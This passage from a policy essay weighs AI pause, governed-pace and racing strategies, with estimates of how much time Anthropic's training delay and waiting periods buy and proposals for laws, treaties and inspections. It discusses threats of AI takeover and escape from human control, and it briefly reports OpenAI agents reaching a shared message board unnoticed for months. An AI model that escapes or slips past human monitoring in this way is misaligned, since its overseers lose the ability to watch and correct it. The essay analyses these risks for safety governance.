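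The effect of a pause also depends on who would take the lead. In November 2026, the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic were OpenAI and Google, whose safety ratings were only somewhat lower. When the leading companies are that close in both ability and care, one company's pause buys little time and does little harm. Its main benefit is that the company's own research stops adding to the danger. In Gan's model, too, most of the benefit of one company's restraint comes from this.

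### Days, weeks and months

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Anthropic's recent steps would buy. Lifland, writing for the group in December 2026, says that delaying pretraining by six weeks sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Making each new model wait before it can help with capability research does more:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
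|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone is an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, and the second is an AI that can do almost any office job. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that the developer keeps the rule throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly builds its own successors. But Anthropic has so far called the rule an experiment. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

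A waiting period adds up because it applies again to each new model. Suppose each generation of models makes research k times as fast, and the developer has to wait w days before using it. During the wait, researchers work at the old speed and do only w/k days' worth of work at the new one, so each generation costs them

w × (1 − 1/k)

days. With a 14-day wait and research that doubles in speed each time, they lose seven days per generation, or four weeks after four generations. This is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's own model, but it shows why the later milestone moves further.

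These delays apply to the developer that waits. If Anthropic reaches the second milestone four weeks late, a rival that was two weeks behind and doesn't wait gets there first, and the world gains only two weeks before someone reaches the milestone.

### Why a late training run costs so little

On Lifland's estimate, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the six-week (42-day) delay. It can do so because researchers keep improving their methods on smaller models while the large run waits, and the company may receive more chips in that time. The run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than the November run would have. The company mainly loses a few weeks' use of the new model and whatever it would have learned from the large run during that time.

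According to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the final training run also uses only about 10% of the computing power used for research and development. The other 90% can still go toward developing better algorithms.

Developers don't always catch up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if (1) the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and (2) developers can then get back to where they would have been. Anthropic's delay probably meets both conditions, since the company plans a start date and is continuing its experiments.

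Cutting the computing power available for experiments would have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better algorithms as the result of experiments, which need computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. For example, its doubling time would rise from four months to eight. The model rules out a possibility many people fear, that AI research keeps accelerating through better software alone. Even so, it suggests that a company would lose much more by leaving its research chips idle for six weeks, or using them to serve customers, than by postponing one run.

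Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. The figure also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, while Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay was to improve security and alignment first. If 100 engineers spend the six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, they add nearly 12 person-years of safety work, which could be worth far more than a three-day delay in dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic could have moved those engineers to safety work without delaying the run.

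Slowing down while improving security might lengthen a developer's lead, because a rival that steals its model weights catches up at once. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so such a slowdown could leave them further ahead of China when the models are most dangerous.

### Spending a lead early or late

A leader can use each month of its lead only once, so it has to choose when. *Slowing AI* argues that time is worth more in the "crunch time" shortly before developers deploy critical models. By then researchers have a clearer idea of what those models look like, AI can help with the safety work, and more people take the danger seriously. A company can also do the extra work needed to make a critical model safe, because the model exists by then. A developer that has already used up its lead can't slow down then without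 falling behind.

In his September essay, Amodei used a similar argument to explain why he supports slowing down now but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

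Amodei had a commercial reason to oppose a pause in 2023, but people without one also doubted that a short pause would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate that year among people worried about AI, whose organisers found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big training runs anyway. Another objection was that the most careful companies would be the most likely to obey and would lose ground to the rest.

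Amodei's argument lacks a rule for when to stop waiting. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's, so a developer could always have a reason to save its lead for later. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks* suggests such a rule. It advises a hypothetical careful developer, Magma, to increase its AI's capabilities aggressively at first and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. Once AI has made software research roughly three times as fast, Magma would turn to safely automating further progress, seeking a long coordinated pause, or even destroying itself as a company. METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The two measures may differ, but under this plan a company in Anthropic's position would probably still be increasing capabilities aggressively.

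Whether a leading developer should wait to use its lead for safety work depends on the chance that it will still have the lead later. Suppose the lead is four months, and a month of safety work near the danger is worth three months of it now. Using the lead later is then worth twelve months of safety work now, compared with four for using it immediately, so waiting is better if there is more than a one in three chance that the developer will still have its lead and be willing to use it. But if AI has doubled everyone's speed by then, the same gap in capability lasts only two months. Using it later is then worth six months of work now, and the chance has to be above two in three.

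The record doesn't support much confidence in that chance. The longest lead so far was OpenAI's year ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, when Amodei thinks extra time would have been least useful, and nobody could have saved that year for 2026. Companies have also weakened their promises to pause as their models became more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that a government waiting to slow down until AI automates programming might change its mind, or might agree that AI had reached that point only after AI had passed more dangerous ones. Slowing down earlier also sets a precedent and gives people practice.

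In August, some members of the group thought slowing down aggressively and immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or weakly good. By December, Lifland said the group favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious.

An early pause can be a poor use of time if it ends too soon. felipecalerof describes a critical window, the range of capability just before AI becomes dangerous, where preparation is most useful. A company that pauses and resumes before reaching this window gains no extra time inside it, and may pass through faster while catching up. Slowing down before the window and staying slow throughout gives the company more time in it. But nobody can be sure where the window begins, and staying inside it longer gives thieves and rivals more time to obtain the model.

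Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this advice better than its six-week delay. The wait sets a developer back little more than a day per generation if each new model speeds up research by only 10%, and seven days if each one doubles the speed. A developer that follows the rule therefore uses little of its lead while AI contributes little to research, and more as the danger grows.

### What rivals did after September

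When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of rival companies agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* was sceptical, arguing that commercial rivals rarely hold back. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

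Other developers kept releasing models, including Google, which released four Gemini 4 models. But Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei's essay, so its rivals had little restraint to match.

OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra was a better opportunity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic respond by releasing only its small Haiku model and holding back any new Opus or Mythos-level model until about the end of the year. The offer would lapse if OpenAI released its next upgrade or anyone else caught up with Opus 5.5. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November. Google had started releasing its new models by then, and OpenAI released another Astra that month, so one of these conditions may already have been met. Such an arrangement is fragile because a release by any one company frees all the others to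 release too.

OpenAI may not have meant the withdrawal as an invitation. Altman described it as a normal decision not to ship a model that would have been bad for users. Not every competitor followed an earlier slowdown at OpenAI. When the company paused some of its training in August, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Developers have made more progress on cooperating than on slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could make a shared slowdown easier to arrange, but joining it doesn't commit a developer to slowing down.

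It is too early to tell how rivals will respond to Anthropic's training delay. Large training runs take months, and a rival that quietly postponed one in December might show no sign of it until well into 2027. Some of the first public criticism was about Amodei's proposed law rather than the delay. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who objected that nobody would watch the regulators who controlled the off switch and that the leading companies would end up writing the rules.

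The delay could still influence others by showing that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. Its June call for a coordinated pause was easy to doubt because the company hadn't slowed down itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the call came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing. In November Anthropic slowed down first, which is more persuasive. But outsiders can't verify the delay, and a step that sets the company back only two or three days probably won't convince China that the United States is willing to slow down.

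## What follows for pausing, continuing or racing?

A leading developer may be able to finish the safety work within its lead if the work takes a few months, but not if it takes ten years, which is far longer than any developer's lead has been. People who want to pause AI development, continue it at a regulated pace or win the race roughly agree on how long the leads are, but they disagree about how long the safety work takes and whether whoever is ahead would use the time for it.

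### Pausing

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland writes that the United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Even then, he writes, the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing, and work to slow China down too.

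The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. They would still earn revenue but have no chips left for training or experiments. A later, looser rule might require 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety research would pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors.

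One of the deals the group would accept is a draft treaty it calls Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

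- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and monitoring
- below 10²², there are no restrictions.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise developers could build more capable models each year without exceeding the limit.

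Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and many useful applications, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they think any lead is far too short. They estimate that an American pause would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would give perhaps a couple of years. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year for an American pause, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

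The claim about leads has held up well, since even GPT-4's exceptional lead lasted only about a year. The claim about safety work is a forecast, and it would be wrong if AI systems could soon do most of the alignment research themselves. The companies hope they will, but Lifland calls their plans for this nebulous.

A long pause also requires China's agreement. According to Alberto, Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". But that proposal came with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of a joint pause.

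### Continuing at a governed pace

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He wants development to continue under a law that binds every American frontier company, and on 30 November 2026 he proposed five elements for it, which Diario TI and UA.News summarise:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
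2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

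States could pass stricter rules, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei leaves the capability levels in the fifth element to an expert agency.

He prefers such levels to a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, but the AI Futures Project now disagrees. In August the group thought a rule based on assessed risk would be ideal if done well, since it slows companies only when there is danger and rewards them for choosing safer methods. But companies would pressure the people assessing the risk, and a hostile government could use a bad assessment to punish a company it disliked. The government's unexplained order against Fable 5 in June makes the worry about political punishment hard to dismiss. A cap on computing power is cruder, but it applies to everyone equally and auditors can check it.

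Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each level, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first level, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

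Altman and Brockman would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and improving that chance to one in four would lower its perplexity to 4. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without its perplexity changing, so there is good reason to use other tests as well, as OpenAI proposes.

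The two plans differ most in who enforces them. Amodei relies on a law, while OpenAI relies on standards shared between companies and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them.

Both plans assume that careful developers can keep the risk low while they continue. Amodei says the right choices can make it very small, but by his own figures this would be difficult. In September he hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The longest lead he mentions, 12 months, would cover only the low end of what he wants. To get more time, the United States would have to reach an agreement with China or slow it down, which Amodei hopes to do through export controls.

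The AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures are much higher than "very small". The group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good American regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. In its example, each of three companies is allowed a risk of about 1% a month. If the risks are independent, the combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures.

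The record supports Amodei's assumption better for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic took the kind of care he has in mind when it held Mythos back while selected defenders used it to find flaws. But OpenAI was at or near the frontier when it went months without noticing that its agents could reach a shared message board. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that careful management can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading in order to influence others.

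### Racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it overwhelming military power, so the United States and its allies must build it before China does. He also thinks a large lead would let them slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment, when a country only just ahead would risk being overtaken if it did the same.

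The Trump administration shares his conclusion but says less about the margin. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China led. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He has also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if they believe in doing so.

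Aschenbrenner's argument makes sense only if the winner uses its lead to work on safety. But several companies share a national lead. If the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of China, it can slow down for only two months before that rival catches up. To use the other six months, the American companies would have to slow down together, and the administration has refused to make them. So in 2026 the United States had some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted, but no good way to use it for safety.

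The government did hold back individual models. Besides the order against Fable 5, officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). These decisions limited who could use finished models but didn't stop the companies from training the next ones.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing is a bad idea if the racers' own assumptions are true. If superintelligence gives its first owner decisive military power, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. China would have less reason to attack if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race. But the racers assume that China understands the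 stakes, and the project would probably be too big to hide. That leaves the case where China thinks it could win, which requires a close race. A close race would leave no margin for safety. The healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wants would provide that margin, but it would also give China the most reason to attack.

They add two further dangers. Only an extremely rapid jump in AI ability could give one country decisive power, and in theory people are also most likely to lose control of the system during such a jump. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

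Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If a country thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back, then restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth

2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

so restraint is better when p is above one half. Reliable inspections could raise p above that level. If racing alone were worth 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and inspections would help only if there were a penalty for cheating. (The numbers are invented.)

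Their optimism about inspections looks less convincing now. They expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In 2026 the companies closest to building superintelligence were also selling chatbots and programming tools, and they used similar chips for that work and for their products.

More recent papers develop the case against racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. The New Indian Express describes what appears to be their model, in which two countries reach one of four outcomes depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control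 and the chance that the prize exists at all. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower rushes to catch up.

Amodei fears the last of these and wants to prevent it by restricting China's access to chips. According to the column, though, the model's follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence about accidents could help more than export controls. But chips also affect how quickly a follower can catch up, so the two measures are compatible.

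### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The AI employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures and asks the US government to support work on the tools that a joint slowdown would need. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The petition does not ask any company to slow down yet, and Nolan quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. The petition is good evidence that people inside the companies think they may need the option of a joint slowdown, but not that they agree on when to use it.

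American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to pause together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and that courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement of this kind, because competitors promise each other not to develop or release products. Even a court that considered the reasons might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when engineers claimed that competing on price would endanger the public.

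A company that pauses by itself faces little legal risk, since it has made no agreement with other companies. The risk grows once companies add commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, which a joint pause needs in order to work. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but Felstead thinks they could still look like an agreement between the companies.

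Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent catastrophes are lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. It also notes that government guidance on sharing cyber threat information doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing law.

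Companies can probably share warnings, but they have no similar assurance that they can agree to wait. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As the article describes it, the bill would not protect an agreement to slow down. A law that ordered every company to stop at the same point would mostly solve the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

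### Who gains from the rules?

Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson finds it especially suspicious that companies want an antitrust exemption as well as regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress.

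The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply and questions the independence of the evaluators. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The New Indian Express adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic chooses and admits its own evaluators. Having a public agency appoint and pay the evaluators would answer much of this criticism.

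Some evidence weighs against the charge of regulatory capture. The column notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them. Amodei's law would also exempt companies below the frontier, and its waiting period would most disadvantage the company whose newest model speeds up research most, which is usually the leader. But a limit on capability could protect the leaders' market share if it stopped a newcomer from overtaking them. The draft bill that leaked in October is better evidence for the critics than the November essay, because the bill includes only narrow powers to halt a model and limits state rules, while the essay rejects broad limits on the states.

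A rule can benefit an industry and also reduce risk. Asking whether it would make the leading companies do something burdensome that an outsider could check is more useful than asking whether the industry would benefit.

### What inspectors can see

A rule on computing power is easier to check than a rule on progress. Inspectors can count chips and find out whether a company is using them to train models or to serve customers. But the New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The column compares this problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

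The AI Futures Project thinks that within the United States, auditors with deep access to the companies, backed by government penalties, would be enough. A treaty with China would need stronger methods, such as devices that monitor the connections between chips, because a state has far more ways to cheat than a company. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. Preparing these methods commits nobody to a pause, so people who disagree about pausing could still support the work.

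### A developer four months ahead

Suppose an American developer has just trained a model that crosses its threshold for cyberattacks. Its closest American rival is four months behind and a Chinese open-weight developer is eight months behind. Adequate safeguards will take six months to build, and the developer will share them.

| Position | The new model | The next model | Longest delay available |
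|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing (AI Futures Project) | Keep it from the public until safeguards are ready | Stop capability research across the country and negotiate with China | About 12 months, or years if China agrees |
| Governed pace (Amodei) | Let a regulator block its release until safeguards are ready | Wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model in research, and proceed only if safety keeps up | About 8 months, the lead over China |
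| Racing (Aschenbrenner) | Use it for national defence and further research | Keep training, and spend the lead when the danger is greatest | 4 months alone, or 8 if American rivals slow down too |

The developer can't remove the immediate danger by pausing its own training, because its rival will have the same hacking ability in month 4, two months before the safeguards are ready. A national pause would stop the rival from developing that ability. Amodei's law would let the rival develop it but block the release until month 6. In a race, only the rival's own policy would restrain it. OpenAI's shared standards might have the same effect as the law if the rival followed them.

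The developer could also call its rival and suggest that both wait until month 6, but based on Felstead's analysis, its lawyers would have good reason to object. The American rules don't bind the Chinese developer. Defenders have until month 8 to fix their systems, or until about month 12 if an American halt leaves the Chinese developer with nothing new to copy.

The advice differs more for the next danger. Suppose a model capable of escaping human control is nine months away at the present pace. If the safety work for it takes 15 months, the developer needs six months of delay. A national pause would provide that, as would Amodei's law if regulators used most of the lead over China. The racing developer would fall two months short unless the government made that developer's American rivals slow down too. If the work takes three years, the developer needs 27 months of delay, which only an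 agreement that includes China could provide.
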